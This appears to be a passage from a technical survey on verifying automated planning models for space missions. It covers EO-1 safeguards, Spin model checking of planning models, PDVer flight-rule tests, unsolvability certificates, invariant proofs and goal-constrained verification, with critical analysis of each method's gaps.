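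The team built the models from the activities and constraints in the satellite's operating procedures. For example, Hyperion, one of the two imaging instruments, could stay on for at most 19 minutes because of heat. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of the satellite reviewed the models. Specialists in each subsystem then listed ways the agent could damage the satellite, and the team added safeguards at several levels. To prevent overheating, the planner's model paired each command to switch an instrument on with one to switch it off in time. SCL also monitored how long the instrument had been on, and the flight software would shut it down if both safeguards failed.

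These layers were less independent than they look. The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from the planner's model, which kept the two consistent but would also have copied any mistake, so those checks would have accepted whatever the model accepted. Cichy and colleagues print an example, the activity for calibrating Hyperion. The comment in the code says the instrument's cover must be open, but the line below it requires the value "closed". The generated SCL script has the same comment and requirement. This may be only a slip in the paper, or the comment may be wrong, since some calibrations do need a closed cover.

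The team also checked the model's fidelity by giving CASPER past requests for images and comparing its command sequences with those the ground team had sent. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, the model might lack a constraint on one of them. The team also played back recorded data from the satellite, so that the software received the commands' real effects. A comparison like this could reveal the spring in the waterworks example if the spring had acted during the recorded period.

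Testing every combination of conditions was impossible. Even with just one normal and one faulty value for each parameter, there were 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, and a test took a few hours on average. The team therefore started from a typical week of operations and varied it. One set of tests drew parameter values at random, with about 95% of them in the expected or acceptable range, and further sets favoured values outside that range. Other tests changed conditions partway through, sometimes by introducing events that the planner's model did not represent. The tests covered more than six years of simulated operations in six months.

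On most of the test computers, a simulator compared the agent's behaviour with the constraints in CASPER's model. Like the Deep Space 1 testers, the EO-1 team did not want to rely on checking the model against itself, so they also wrote a *safety monitor* without reference to either of the agent's models. The monitor read the agent's commands and tracked each safety rule with a small state machine. For the limit on Hyperion, the machine could start counting at the "on" command and report a violation if no "off" command followed within 19 minutes.

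The monitor could catch an omission in the model only if a test led the planner to break the missing rule. Its rules also came from the same reviews as the model's, so a hazard that no reviewer had thought of would have been missing from both. Still, the agent made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004 and did well enough to take over the satellite's normal operations.

### From activities to processes

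Havelund and colleagues wanted to examine far more plans than people can read. They wrote that engineers typically inspected about a hundred. In 2005, Margaret Smith, Gerard Holzmann and others at JPL had already tried the model checker Spin on ASPEN models. They reported a counterexample about data buffers, which other researchers later disputed. Havelund and colleagues built a tool called MAP that automatically translates AML into Spin's input language.

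The tool turns each activity into a *process*, a small program that runs alongside others. The process has two steps, one for the start of the activity and one for its end. Each step has a *guard*, a condition the process waits for before taking the step. No other process can act during a step, but other activities can start or end between the two steps.

For example, a rover activity might drill a hole and store the results in a data buffer. Its start step waits until the buffer is free and empty and the battery has enough power, then reserves the buffer and subtracts the power. The end step waits for any activity that has to finish first, and for any other activity that still needs the buffer to be empty, then releases the buffer and marks it as full. Each step also records that it has happened, so an engineer can write properties about the order of events.

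A plan is then an order of starts and ends that the guards allow, and Spin searches for orders that satisfy or violate a given formula. Two activities without constraints have four events, which can occur in six orders. Three activities have 90 possible orders, and ten have about 2.4 quadrillion. Many of these orders pass through the same states, so Spin does not need to follow each one separately. Each activity is waiting, running or finished, so ten activities have at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, leaving aside resources. But a hundred activities could have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Guards rule out many of these. A modeller can shrink the search further by adding constraints, but the planner then has fewer ways to respond to unexpected events.

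MAP's translation omits durations and other time values, real numbers, priorities, and a feature that lets an activity change a value belonging to the activity that called it. AML models can also call C++ functions, for instance to calculate how much power an activity needs. MAP marks these calls, and an engineer has to replace them by hand.

Unlike the earlier UPPAAL translation, this one keeps only the order of events. Havelund and colleagues argue that engineers can check many properties of interest without reasoning about time. If the only change is to remove time limits, the translated model allows every order that the original allows, and probably more. In that case, if a search of the translated model finishes without finding a conflict, the original has none either. But a counterexample may depend on an order that the real durations make impossible.

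Other omissions are riskier. If an engineer's replacement function overstates the power that drilling needs, the translated model may exclude plans that the original allows, including unsafe ones. The translated model also could not express some timing requirements, such as Hyperion's 19-minute limit, although overheating was on the EO-1 team's list of hazards.

### The drilling rover

Havelund and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small model of a rover that drills, charges its battery and *uplinks* its results to a spacecraft overhead. The battery starts with 75 units of power and must stay between 10 and 100. In one experiment, the rover either only charges, or performs all three activities and must finish charging before it finishes drilling.

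| Activity | Condition on the data buffer | Power | Effect on the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill to depth 7 | free and empty | −70 | full at the end |
| Uplink | free | −30 | none |
| Charge | none | +25 | none |

The figure of 70 comes from a C++ function in the original model. The engineer's replacement multiplies the depth by ten.

To make Spin produce a plan, an engineer asks it to prove that none exists. The first property was F u, where u means that an uplink ends, and Havelund and colleagues asked Spin to show that no execution satisfies it. Spin returned an execution that does, but in that execution the rover uplinked before it had drilled anything. Drilling marked the buffer as full, but uplinking did not require it to be full. The repaired activity has two more lines:

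```
activity uplink {
  reservations =
    buffer,
    buffer_sv must_be "full",      // the missing precondition
    buffer_sv change_to "empty",   // the missing effect
    power use 30;
}
```

Havelund and colleagues ran the same search again, and this time Spin found no execution with an uplink, so the rover could no longer do its job. The rover now has to finish drilling before it uplinks. It cannot drill right away, since 75 − 70 leaves 5 units, below the minimum of 10. If it charges to 100 first, drilling leaves 30 units, and the uplink would take it to 0. The shortage was already in the first version of the model, but the first search did not reveal it because an uplink without drilling needs only 30 of the 75 units.

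Havelund and colleagues then raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110, and Spin found an acceptable plan. The rover starts drilling, which lowers the power to 15, and charges to 40 before the drilling ends. The uplink then leaves exactly 10. This plan would also work with a capacity of 85, but the larger capacity allows the rover to charge first.

In a toy example, the battery figure can be any number. On a real rover, changing it from 75 to 85 in a file would not add charge to the battery, and a planner using the new number could run the battery below its safe minimum. If 75 was the true figure, the engineers would have to change the experiment. A hole of depth 6 would work, because it uses 60 units and leaves 10 at the end.

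The third search tested a safety property. Havelund and colleagues asked whether any execution satisfies ¬d U u, where d means that drilling ends. Such an execution would contain an uplink with no completed drilling before it. Spin found none. Before the change to the battery, this search would also have found nothing, but the result would have been vacuous because no uplink was possible.

All three searches look for one execution that satisfies a formula. Model checkers more often test whether a formula is true of every execution, but this is awkward for planning models because many of their executions never reach the goal. The rover can choose to do nothing but charge, or it can run out of power and get stuck. A requirement that every execution end in an uplink would therefore fail even in a good model. Havelund and colleagues can state the drilling rule as a test of every execution, but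 they have to make it apply only to those with an uplink, as in F u → F(d ∧ F u). They find this more complicated than searching for a single bad plan.

### The conflict on the data recorder

The EO-1 model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities, and MAP turned it into about 4,000 lines for Spin. Havelund and colleagues checked one property, that no activity could read from the satellite's data recorder while another was writing to it. The model's designers worried about this conflict because both imaging instruments used the same recorder. In AML, an activity prevents the conflict by reserving the recorder before it starts and releasing it at the end. If a modeller forgot the reservation in a single activity, the model would permit a conflict.

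Havelund and colleagues expressed the property with a counter. Such a counter can go up when an activity starts using the recorder and down when it stops, so a value of two means a conflict. They ran two searches, each on one processor and on eight, and neither found a violation.

| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
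| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Eight processors were nearly eight times as fast in both cases, so more hardware would probably have extended the search. But neither search covered all the model's states.

### What a partial search can miss

A model checker normally keeps each state it visits in memory so that it can recognise the state if it reaches it again. At 100 bytes each, 2.5 billion states would need 250 gigabytes. Spin can save most of this memory with *bit-state hashing*, which Havelund and colleagues used in both searches.

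The checker starts with a long row of bits, all set to 0. A *hash function* maps each state to a position in the row. When the checker reaches a state whose bit is 0, it changes the bit to 1 and explores the state. If the bit is already 1, the checker treats the state as already visited and turns back. It no longer stores the state itself, so each state takes up one or a few bits instead of hundreds.

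However, two different states can share a bit. The checker then skips the one it reaches second, along with any states it could have reached only through that one. Suppose that, in the faulty waterworks model, the state with an open valve and a running pump had the same bit as the starting state. The checker would skip that state without trying "close", and would report no violation even though the model permits one.

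If a tenth of the bits are 1, a new state has about a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly skipped. With two hash functions, the checker skips a state only if both of its bits are 1, which reduces the chance to about one in a hundred at the same proportion. Skipping states can make Spin miss a violation, but the translated model permits any violation Spin reports, because Spin has followed every step of the counterexample.

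Havelund and colleagues say their result shows "with high probability the absence of unsafe plans". They give no figure for this probability, and it would be hard to calculate one. The total number of states is unknown, so the 2.5 billion explored might be most of them or a tiny fraction. The explored states are also not a random sample, because a search follows some branches before others, and the states it misses may be concentrated in a part of the model it hardly explored.

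However, a forgotten reservation would probably cause conflicts in many states, since the faulty activity could overlap with any other that used the recorder. A search of billions of states would likely find one. The result is therefore good evidence against a simple omission of this kind, but weaker evidence against a conflict that needs a rare combination of events.

Two simple experiments would have made the evidence easier to judge, but Havelund and colleagues report neither. They could have deleted one reservation to see how soon Spin found the conflict. They could also have searched for a state in which some activity was using the recorder, to make sure that the check didn't pass only because nothing ever used it. Their check also covered only one hazard, and it could not show whether the model's reservations matched how the real recorder worked.

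### Mars rovers since 2023

NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner on Mars since October 2023, and its scientific productivity has risen by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The team validated the planner mainly by testing. Reich and Chien considered EO-1's method of varying whole scenarios insufficient for a more complex vehicle in a less predictable environment. Their team mostly tested one capability at a time, in 182 test cases, and also converted plans the rover had already carried out under the old system. Testing led to 59 problem reports, and six more anomalies appeared in flight. The tests ran the planner with its battery and heating models, but only in selected cases. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) mentions model checking among the methods for the rover's flight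 software in general, but neither paper describes a search of all the plans the planner's model allows.

Part of that model is also new each time, because operators send a file of activities with time windows, resource limits and *dependencies*, such as a rule that one activity may start only if another has succeeded. Parjan and Gaines describe a cautious rule for mistakes in these files. If a dependency refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, the software treats the condition as false, so the dependent activity does not run. But if an operator forgets a dependency, the planner has one fewer restriction, as with a missing precondition in PDDL. Tests before deployment cannot find that omission, because the file does not exist yet.

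In December 2025, engineers at JPL also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan two drives of 210 and 246 metres for the Perseverance rover. Claude chose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. This checked each plan, like replaying a PDDL plan in a validator, but did not cover other routes that Claude might have proposed from the same information. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers' own review led to minor changes. Ground images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers adjusted the route there. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance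 Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) explains that in October 2026 people on Earth were still choosing the waypoints for routine drives, while the rover steered itself between them.

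## PDVer: using a planner to test a PDDL model against flight rules

The engineers who ran Claude's two drives through a virtual Perseverance rover were checking individual plans. The usual tool for checking a single PDDL plan is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Checking a domain model is harder, because a model can permit an unlimited number of plans and any one of them might break a safety rule. PDVer, a tool from 2009, uses the planner itself to search for plans that do.

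### What VAL checks

VAL takes a domain model, a problem and one plan. It starts from the initial state, checks whether each action's preconditions hold when the action happens, applies the effects, and checks whether the goal holds at the end. Howey and colleagues built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. If a plan fails, VAL also suggests how to repair it.

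Conditions that must hold throughout an action take more work to check. Suppose t⁴ − 3t + 1 must stay above zero from time 0 to time 3. Its value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at time 1, so checking only the two ends would miss the violation. VAL therefore has to find out whether the expression reaches zero in between.

VAL would still accept "open", "start", "close" in the faulty waterworks model, and accepting one plan gives no information about the others.

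### Flight rules and vacuous results

*Flight rules* are conditions that a spacecraft or rover must respect to avoid damage or failure. In *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009) give the example of a rover having to stow its scientific instruments whenever it moves. They had seen engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center check planning models against such rules by hand, relying on their own expertise, with no guarantee of coverage.

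In 1998, Pecheur helped translate a planning model for three model checkers. With PDVer, he and his colleagues avoided translation, partly because a full model could have too many states to search and because durations and costs are hard to express in a model checker's language. They also worried about vacuous results. For example, the stowing rule in temporal logic is G(moving → stowed). If a mistake in the model prevents the rover from ever moving, the rule is true in every state, so a model checker reports that it holds.

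PDVer turns a flight rule into several test cases and writes each one as constraints in PDDL3, the version of PDDL that can restrict a plan's whole sequence of states. An engineer adds the constraints to the original model and runs the planner. In a *positive* test, the constraints describe plans that obey the rule in a particular way, and the engineer expects the planner to find one. In a *negative* test, they describe plans that break the rule, and the engineer hopes that none exists.

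### Deriving test cases from a rule

PDVer derives its test cases from the rule, using an extension of *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical flight software. The Deep Space 1 testers instead combined input values, as in all-pairs testing.

MC/DC applies to decisions in a program, such as "if a or b, then …". The tests must give each condition both possible values, and must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for "a or b":

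| a | b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | false |

The first and third rows differ only in a, and their outcomes differ. The second and third rows differ only in b, and their outcomes also differ. A row with both conditions true would not help, because changing either one alone would leave the outcome true. A *trap formula* describes the situations in which a condition decides the outcome. The two trap formulas for a are a ∧ ¬b, where a being true makes the outcome true, and ¬a ∧ ¬b, where a being false makes it false.

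A flight rule concerns a whole sequence of states, so the idea needs a new definition. In *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat (2009) call a sequence an adequate test of condition a in formula φ if φ is true of the sequence and changing only the values of a could make φ false. The model does not have to permit the changed sequence, which is used only for comparison.

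Take the rule that a rover must at some point send either a picture of a rock (a) or a chemical analysis of it (b), written F(a ∨ b). With [φ]ₐ for the trap formula of φ with respect to a, the derivation uses two of Pecheur and colleagues' rules:

- [a ∨ b]ₐ = a ∧ ¬b
- [F φ]ₐ = F φ ∧ G(φ → [φ]ₐ)

Substituting a ∨ b for φ gives

[F(a ∨ b)]ₐ = F(a ∨ b) ∧ G((a ∨ b) → (a ∧ ¬b)).

In any state where b is true, the implication fails, since its left side is true and its right side is false. Where b is false, both sides reduce to a, so the implication holds. It is therefore equivalent to ¬b, and the trap formula becomes

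F(a ∨ b) ∧ G ¬b.

The planner must find a plan in which the rover sends a picture and never sends an analysis. An earlier measure, unique first cause, required only that the picture be what satisfied the rule in the first state where the rule held. It would have accepted a plan in which the rover sends a picture and later an analysis, even though the rule would hold without the picture. Pecheur and colleagues proved that their trap formulas pick out exactly the adequate tests, provided each condition occurs only once in the rule or repeated occurrences count as separate conditions.

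For the stowing rule, which is equivalent to G(¬moving ∨ stowed), the same method gives three tests:

| Test | What the plan must contain | Hoped-for result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, for "stowed" | The rule always holds, and at some point the rover moves with its instruments stowed | a plan |
| Positive, for "moving" | The rule always holds, and at some point the rover stands still with its instruments out | a plan |
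| Negative | At some point the rover moves with its instruments out | no plan |

In PDDL3, the first test would look like this:

```
(:constraints (and
  (always (or (not (moving rover0)) (stowed rover0)))
  (sometime (and (moving rover0) (stowed rover0)))))
```

If the rover can never move in the model, no plan satisfies the second constraint, which exposes the vacuous result. An engineer using a model checker could also check whether the rover can move, but would have to think of doing so.

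### Three tests on the Rovers domain

Raimondi and colleagues tried PDVer on Rovers, a competition model in which rovers drive between waypoints, analyse soil and rock, and send back data. They used the planner MIPS-XXL, which supports PDDL3. The added constraints did not noticeably lengthen its search.

Raimondi and colleagues' first rule was that if rover0 is at a waypoint, it will eventually have a rock analysis from there. One of the generated tests required that, for every waypoint, rover0 not be there and never obtain a rock analysis from it. The planner found no plan. They explain that the problem does not let the rover be at every waypoint, and stress that the result does not indicate an error in the model. But the constraint as printed requires the rover to be at none of the waypoints, and the rover has to start at one, so the test was probably impossible to satisfy.

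They then replaced "every waypoint" with waypoint1, which the rover does visit, and the planner found a plan. The third rule was that if rover0 has a soil analysis from a waypoint, it will eventually send that data. The test for sending the data failed because it again covered every waypoint, and waypoint1 had no soil analysis.

In two of the three cases, the planner found no plan because of how the test treated "every waypoint", and an engineer had to work this out. All three were positive tests, and Raimondi and colleagues do not report a negative test on Rovers, so their example does not show PDVer catching a model that permits an unsafe plan.

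The first rule also shows a limit of PDDL3. In standard temporal logic, a condition outside any temporal operator refers only to the first state, so the rule as written applies only to the waypoint where the rover starts. To apply it throughout the plan, an engineer would write G(at waypoint → F analysis), which nests one temporal operator inside another. PDDL3 has an operator for this pattern, `sometime-after`, but does not allow nesting in general. PDVer could therefore handle only rules without nesting, and Raimondi and colleagues were looking for equivalents without nesting for some of the nested rules.

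### The six outcomes

A planner can fail to find a plan that exists. Raimondi and colleagues therefore distinguish the plans the model permits from the smaller set the planner can find, which gives six possible outcomes. They assume the planner is sound, so the model permits any plan it returns.

| Case | Test | Do plans of this kind exist in the model? | Planner's result | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
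| (a) | positive | no | no plan | The condition can never decide whether the rule holds |
| (b) | positive | yes, but the planner cannot find them | no plan | The test should have succeeded |
| (c) | positive | yes | plan | The test succeeds |
| (d) | negative | no | no plan | The model rules out the violation |
| (e) | negative | yes, but the planner cannot find them | no plan | The model permits a violation, and nobody sees it |
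| (f) | negative | yes | plan | The plan reveals an error in the model |

The engineer sees only whether the planner returned a plan, so cases (a) and (b) look the same, as do (d) and (e). Confusing (a) with (b) wastes little more than time, because someone will investigate a positive test that fails. Confusing (d) with (e) is dangerous, because the engineer was hoping the planner would find no plan and has little reason to investigate when it doesn't.

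Suppose an engineer tests the faulty waterworks model with a planner that searches only plans of up to two actions. In the negative test, the planner looks for a plan in which the pump runs against a closed valve. The shortest such plan has three actions, "open", "start" and "close", so the planner stops without finding it, and the engineer concludes that the model is safe. A planner that runs out of time or memory at least gives some warning. Raimondi and colleagues consider it worse when the planner stops normally without a plan, because it would do the same in case (d).

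An incomplete planner can miss an unsafe plan when it is used to test a model, though incompleteness does no harm when the planner works from a safe model. Even a complete planner could rule out unsafe plans only for the particular objects, initial state and goal in the problem file.

### Certificates that no plan exists

One remedy is to require evidence from the planner when it reports that no plan exists. In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert note that users previously had to trust such reports blindly. Their certificate describes a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no goal state, and has no action leading out of it, so no sequence of actions can reach the goal.

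For a negative test, the goal is the unsafe state. In the corrected waterworks model, the certificate could be the three states other than "valve closed, pump on". A small program can confirm that every allowed action from those three states leads to one of them, without repeating the planner's search. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), the same researchers added certificates to an existing planner and found the overhead tolerable.

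Actions with durations need a different kind of certificate. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) translates the planning problem into timed automata, the state machines with clocks that the UPPAAL model checker also uses. A bug in the translation could make an unsafe model look safe, so Wang and Abdulaziz proved the translator correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A fast but unverified model checker then searches the automata and produces a certificate, which a verified program checks. The method applies to one grounded problem at a time, and its numerical quantities must be integers. Certificates can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

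### Encoding a model with durations in temporal logic

In *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri use a verifier instead of the planner and can also ask questions that do not depend on one initial state. They write their models in the Action Notation Modeling Language (ANML), which is designed for actions with durations.

Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a person in a dark cellar with two broken fuses and one match. The match burns for 5 time units, mending a fuse takes 2, the light must last throughout each repair, and the person has only one free hand. A repair could begin at time 2.25, 2.251 or any moment in between, so the model has infinitely many states. The researchers therefore use a version of linear temporal logic whose variables can hold rational numbers.

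The encoding has a variable for the current time and three more for each action: whether it is running, when it started and how long it lasts. Formulas describe which changes are allowed. For example, an action must end exactly when its duration has passed, and a fact may change only if something in the model changes it. A sequence of states that satisfies all the formulas represents a possible execution.

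Cimatti and colleagues proved that the complete encoding, with the initial state and goal, can be satisfied if and only if the problem has a plan. A proof that nothing satisfies it is therefore a proof that no plan exists, which distinguishes case (d) from case (e). They also proved that the encoding of the model alone covers every possible execution, whatever the initial state and goal. This allows two checks on the model itself:

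- *Can an action ever happen?* If no execution contains the action, its conditions are impossible to meet from any initial state. This would catch the mistyped precondition that kept the waterworks pump from ever starting.
- *Can two actions overlap?* In the cellar, the two repairs cannot, because each needs the free hand.

Engineers can add their own properties, including flight rules. These checks leave out external events scheduled in the problem file unless the engineer puts them back.

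The logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it. The verifier may never finish, but when it reports that no execution exists, that result is proven. The prototype was fast on small handwritten models and could check whether actions were executable in every domain from the 2014 planning competition, but it could not handle full planning problems of realistic size from the competition.

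The encoding also prevents an action from overlapping with another copy of itself unless the modeller writes in several copies. This restriction would hide a fault in the Rovers model.

### Proving invariants from the action schemas

Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith, in *Extracting Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Lifted Temporal Planning Domains*, found that fault by analysing action schemas without grounding them. They looked for *mutual exclusion invariants*. These are sets of facts of which at most one can be true at a time, if at most one is true at the start. Their main aim was to give planners more compact models, but they also recommend the method for debugging.

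Suppose that a waterworks has many pumping stations, each with one valve and one pump, and that the model has the facts closed(s) and running(s) for each station s. The pump never runs against a closed valve if at most one of the two is ever true. To prove this, the method looks at every schema that adds one of the facts and tests whether it excludes the other:

- "Start" adds running(s) and requires closed(s) to be false, so it passes.
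- The correct version of "close" adds closed(s) and requires running(s) to be false, so it passes.
- The faulty version of "close" adds closed(s) without mentioning running(s), so it fails.

"Open" and "stop" only remove facts from the set, so they cannot cause a violation. This argument holds for any number of stations. For properties of this form, the method described in the October 2017 preprint is therefore an exception to Shrinah and Eder's statement that every existing method needed a grounded model.

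Actions with durations can interfere with one another, so Bernardini and colleagues also check how they overlap. In the Rovers model with durations, they expected a rover's storage compartment to be either full or empty, but the method could not prove it. Looking into the reason, they found that two overlapping "drop" actions and one "sample soil" action could make the compartment full and empty at once. For instance:

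1. Both drops start while the compartment is full.
2. The first drop ends and leaves the compartment empty.
3. The rover starts to collect a new sample, which requires an empty compartment.
4. The second drop ends and marks the compartment as empty again.
5. The sampling ends and marks it as full, but does not remove the "empty" mark.

A planner could then use a compartment that the model treats as empty even though it holds a sample. Bernardini and colleagues repaired the model by adding a condition that the compartment stay full throughout a drop, so the first drop can no longer empty it while the second is under way.

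The method does not always reach a verdict. If "start" required open(s) to be true, instead of closed(s) to be false, the test would not account for the fact that an open valve is not closed, and would return "Possibly Not Invariant" even for a safe model. This would be a false alarm, whereas a planner that misses a plan in a negative test can make an unsafe model look safe.

The method also proves only that certain facts can never be true together. It could handle the stowing rule if the model had a fact for "instruments out", which must never be true while "moving" is, but it could not show that a rover will eventually send its data. It ignores numbers and, like the EO-1 translation, exact durations, so it cannot prove properties such as EO-1's 19-minute limit.

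### Restricting the initial state

An invariant protects a system only if it holds in the initial state. If a problem file starts with the pump on and the valve closed, the proof about pumping stations does not apply. PDDL allows such problem files. In Blocksworld, a standard model in which a planner stacks blocks, a problem file can even place a block on top of itself.

*Verifinsta* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2026) presents a tool that tests whether a problem starts from a legal state. The modeller adds logical rules that define a fact called "legal". The tool then removes every action from the model and makes "legal" the goal. With no actions, the only possible plan is the empty one, which works only if the initial state is legal. VAL can do the final step because there is only one plan to check.

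Grundke and colleagues ran the tool on 1,688 problems from nine competition domains. It classified 1,560 as legal and 13 as illegal, and ran out of time or memory on the other 115. Five of the illegal problems were from Rovers, and in four of these no rover had the equipment for a required picture or analysis. The legality rules can also be wrong. In one domain, the first version of the rules rejected 127 of 188 problems. This was mostly because the number of food portions it required didn't match the number used by the program that had generated the problems, so Grundke and colleagues changed the rule.

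This test supplies the condition that an invariant needs, but it does not show that any plan is safe. Engineers could prove the invariant once from the schemas, then check each new initial state before planning begins. If the check did not finish, they would have to reject the problem.

Proofs of this kind can also cover an infinite set of problems at once. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) automatically convert PDDL models into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states which initial states and goals are valid. A language model then writes a program that produces plans, and a proof that every valid problem gets a plan that works. With GPT-5.6-Sol, this succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. The researchers aimed to prove that the plans reach their goals, but they also give the language model lemmas showing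 that actions keep a valid state valid. If the definition of a valid state included the stowing rule, proving such a lemma would show that the rule holds throughout every plan the PDDL model permits from a valid start, including plans the program would never produce.

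## Goal-constrained verification: which counterexamples count

A domain model can permit unsafe sequences of actions that no reasonable planner would return. Most methods described so far treat such a sequence as a fault in the model. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model formal verification of safety properties*, argue that this leads engineers to pursue faults that don't matter, and that a violation should count only if it occurs in a plan for the planner's actual goal.

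### The microwave and the data buffer

Shrinah and Eder illustrate the problem with a microwave oven whose door is open at the start. Starting the oven with the door open leads to an error state, while closing the door first lets it heat. The safety property is G ¬Error. A model checker with no goal returns the counterexample ⟨StartOven⟩. A planner with the goal Heat would never return that sequence, because it neither reaches the goal nor begins any plan that does. It would instead return ⟨CloseDoor, StartOven⟩, which is safe.

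A designer who sees the counterexample may add conditions to the model until it disappears, and those conditions may block plans that the system needs or introduce new faults. Engineers may also overlook a real counterexample among irrelevant ones. In the microwave example, though, the obvious repair is harmless, because requiring the door to be shut before the oven starts blocks no useful plan. Shrinah and Eder don't report a case in which a designer over-restricted a real model.

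Shrinah and Eder cite a published counterexample that they consider irrelevant. It comes from *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005), part of the early JPL work with Spin. As they describe it, the model had two data-producing activities, two data-consuming activities and a buffer for four blocks of data. The planner's goal was to schedule data production five times, and the property was that every plan should include all five. Spin found a sequence in which both data-consuming activities came first, while the buffer was empty. Four rounds of data production then filled the buffer, with nothing left to clear it, so the fifth never happened.

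Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this sequence, since it doesn't achieve the goal. That is true almost by definition, because the property and the goal are the same here. A check limited to sequences that reach the goal could not have failed, whatever else the model permits. The objection also depends on the assumption that the planner must schedule all five activities. A planner that may leave out an activity that doesn't fit could return a schedule with four.

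The sequence is also a reason to recheck the model, because the data-consuming activities ran with no data to consume. In the drilling-rover model that Havelund and colleagues later checked, a missing precondition allowed an uplink from an empty buffer. An engineer who discarded Margaret Smith and colleagues' counterexample because it didn't reach the goal might never check whether Smith's model was also missing a precondition.

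### Valid counterexamples and how to find them

For a model D, an initial state s₀, a goal g and a safety property p, Shrinah and Eder define a *valid counterexample* as a sequence of actions that violates p, achieves g from s₀, and contains no shorter subsequence that also achieves g. A subsequence is what remains after deleting actions anywhere in the sequence and keeping the rest in order. A plan that contains a shorter subsequence achieving g is *redundant*. The third condition excludes plans padded with actions that serve only to violate p.

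To make a model checker look for valid counterexamples, an engineer takes three steps:

1. *Check that the goal is reachable.* The engineer asks the model checker to prove ¬F g, that the goal never holds. The proof should fail, and the counterexample is then a plan. If the proof succeeded, there would be no plans at all, and the result of the third step would be vacuous.
2. *Block every action once the goal holds.* The engineer adds ¬g to the guard of every action. The altered model, M′, halts in the first state that satisfies g.
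3. *Check ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g) in M′.* F ¬p means that p fails in some state, and F g means that some state satisfies the goal. A sequence that does both makes the formula false, so it is a counterexample. A sequence that breaks the rule but never reaches the goal leaves the formula true, and the checker ignores it.

The proof treats p as a condition on single states, such as "the pump is not running against a closed valve". The second step rules out violations that come after the goal, so the violation must occur before the goal state or in it.

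In the faulty waterworks model, "close" lacks its condition on the pump. If the goal is a running pump, the second step adds "the pump is not running" to the guard of every action, which supplies the condition missing from "close". M′ then cannot reach the unsafe state, so the check passes while the fault remains in the domain model. A planner with this goal would indeed stop after "open" and "start". But if the valve starts open with the pump running, and the goal is a closed valve, then ⟨close⟩ is a valid counterexample to the same model.

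Shrinah and Eder write that earlier studies with model checkers did not specify a goal. This slightly understates the work of Havelund and colleagues, who limited one version of their drilling rule to executions with an uplink. Shrinah and Eder's newer contribution is halting at the goal.

### A gap in the proof

According to Shrinah and Eder, the method returns a counterexample that a planner could reach if and only if one exists. This claim holds in one direction: if such a counterexample exists, the method returns one. A plan that passes through a goal state before its last action is redundant, because the actions up to that point already achieve the goal. A non-redundant plan therefore reaches the goal only at its end, so blocking actions after the goal removes no non-redundant plans. If the model checker searches all of M′ and finds no counterexample, every non-redundant plan is safe.

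The other half fails, because blocking actions after the goal doesn't prevent needless actions before it. In the faulty waterworks example, suppose the valve is open and the pump is running at the start, and the goal is a stopped pump. The plan ⟨stop⟩ is enough, but M′ also permits ⟨close, stop⟩, which leaves the pump running against a closed valve before stopping it. The model checker can return this sequence as a counterexample, since p fails and the sequence reaches g. It isn't valid under the definition, because deleting "close" leaves a plan that works. The check therefore fails even though no valid counterexample exists for this goal.

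The proof shows that the violation doesn't come after the goal, and concludes from this that the counterexample satisfies the definition, without ruling out detours. An engineer could filter out counterexamples with detours afterwards by deleting actions from each one and replaying what is left, but even an 11-action sequence has 2,047 possible deletions. The model checker would also have to keep searching after each rejected counterexample.

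A simpler repair is to redefine a valid counterexample as one that violates p and first reaches the goal in its last state. The sequences in M′ that reach the goal are exactly those that first reach it in their last state, so both halves of the proof hold. Shrinah and Eder limit their results to planners that never return redundant plans, and mention a "weaker form of non-redundancy" as future work. They may have had a definition like this in mind.

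With the repaired definition, a pass covers any sound planner that stops at the first goal state, even one that takes detours, which is broader than the paper claims. Soundness alone doesn't prevent detours such as ⟨close, stop⟩. A planner that returned it would actually run the pump against a closed valve, so it seems better for the check to report it.

### Using a planner instead of a model checker

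The second method gives the job to a planner that supports PDDL3's constraints on whole trajectories. The engineer keeps the original goal and adds the negation of the safety property as a constraint. For the waterworks, the addition would be:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime (and (running pump1) (not (open valve1)))))
```

The planner now has to find a plan that achieves the goal and breaks the rule along the way. A planner such as MIPS-XXL first turns the constraint into a small automaton that detects the violation. It then adds the automaton to the model as extra facts and effects, and extends the goal to require that the automaton has detected the violation. The resulting problem can be written in an older version of PDDL, without trajectory constraints.

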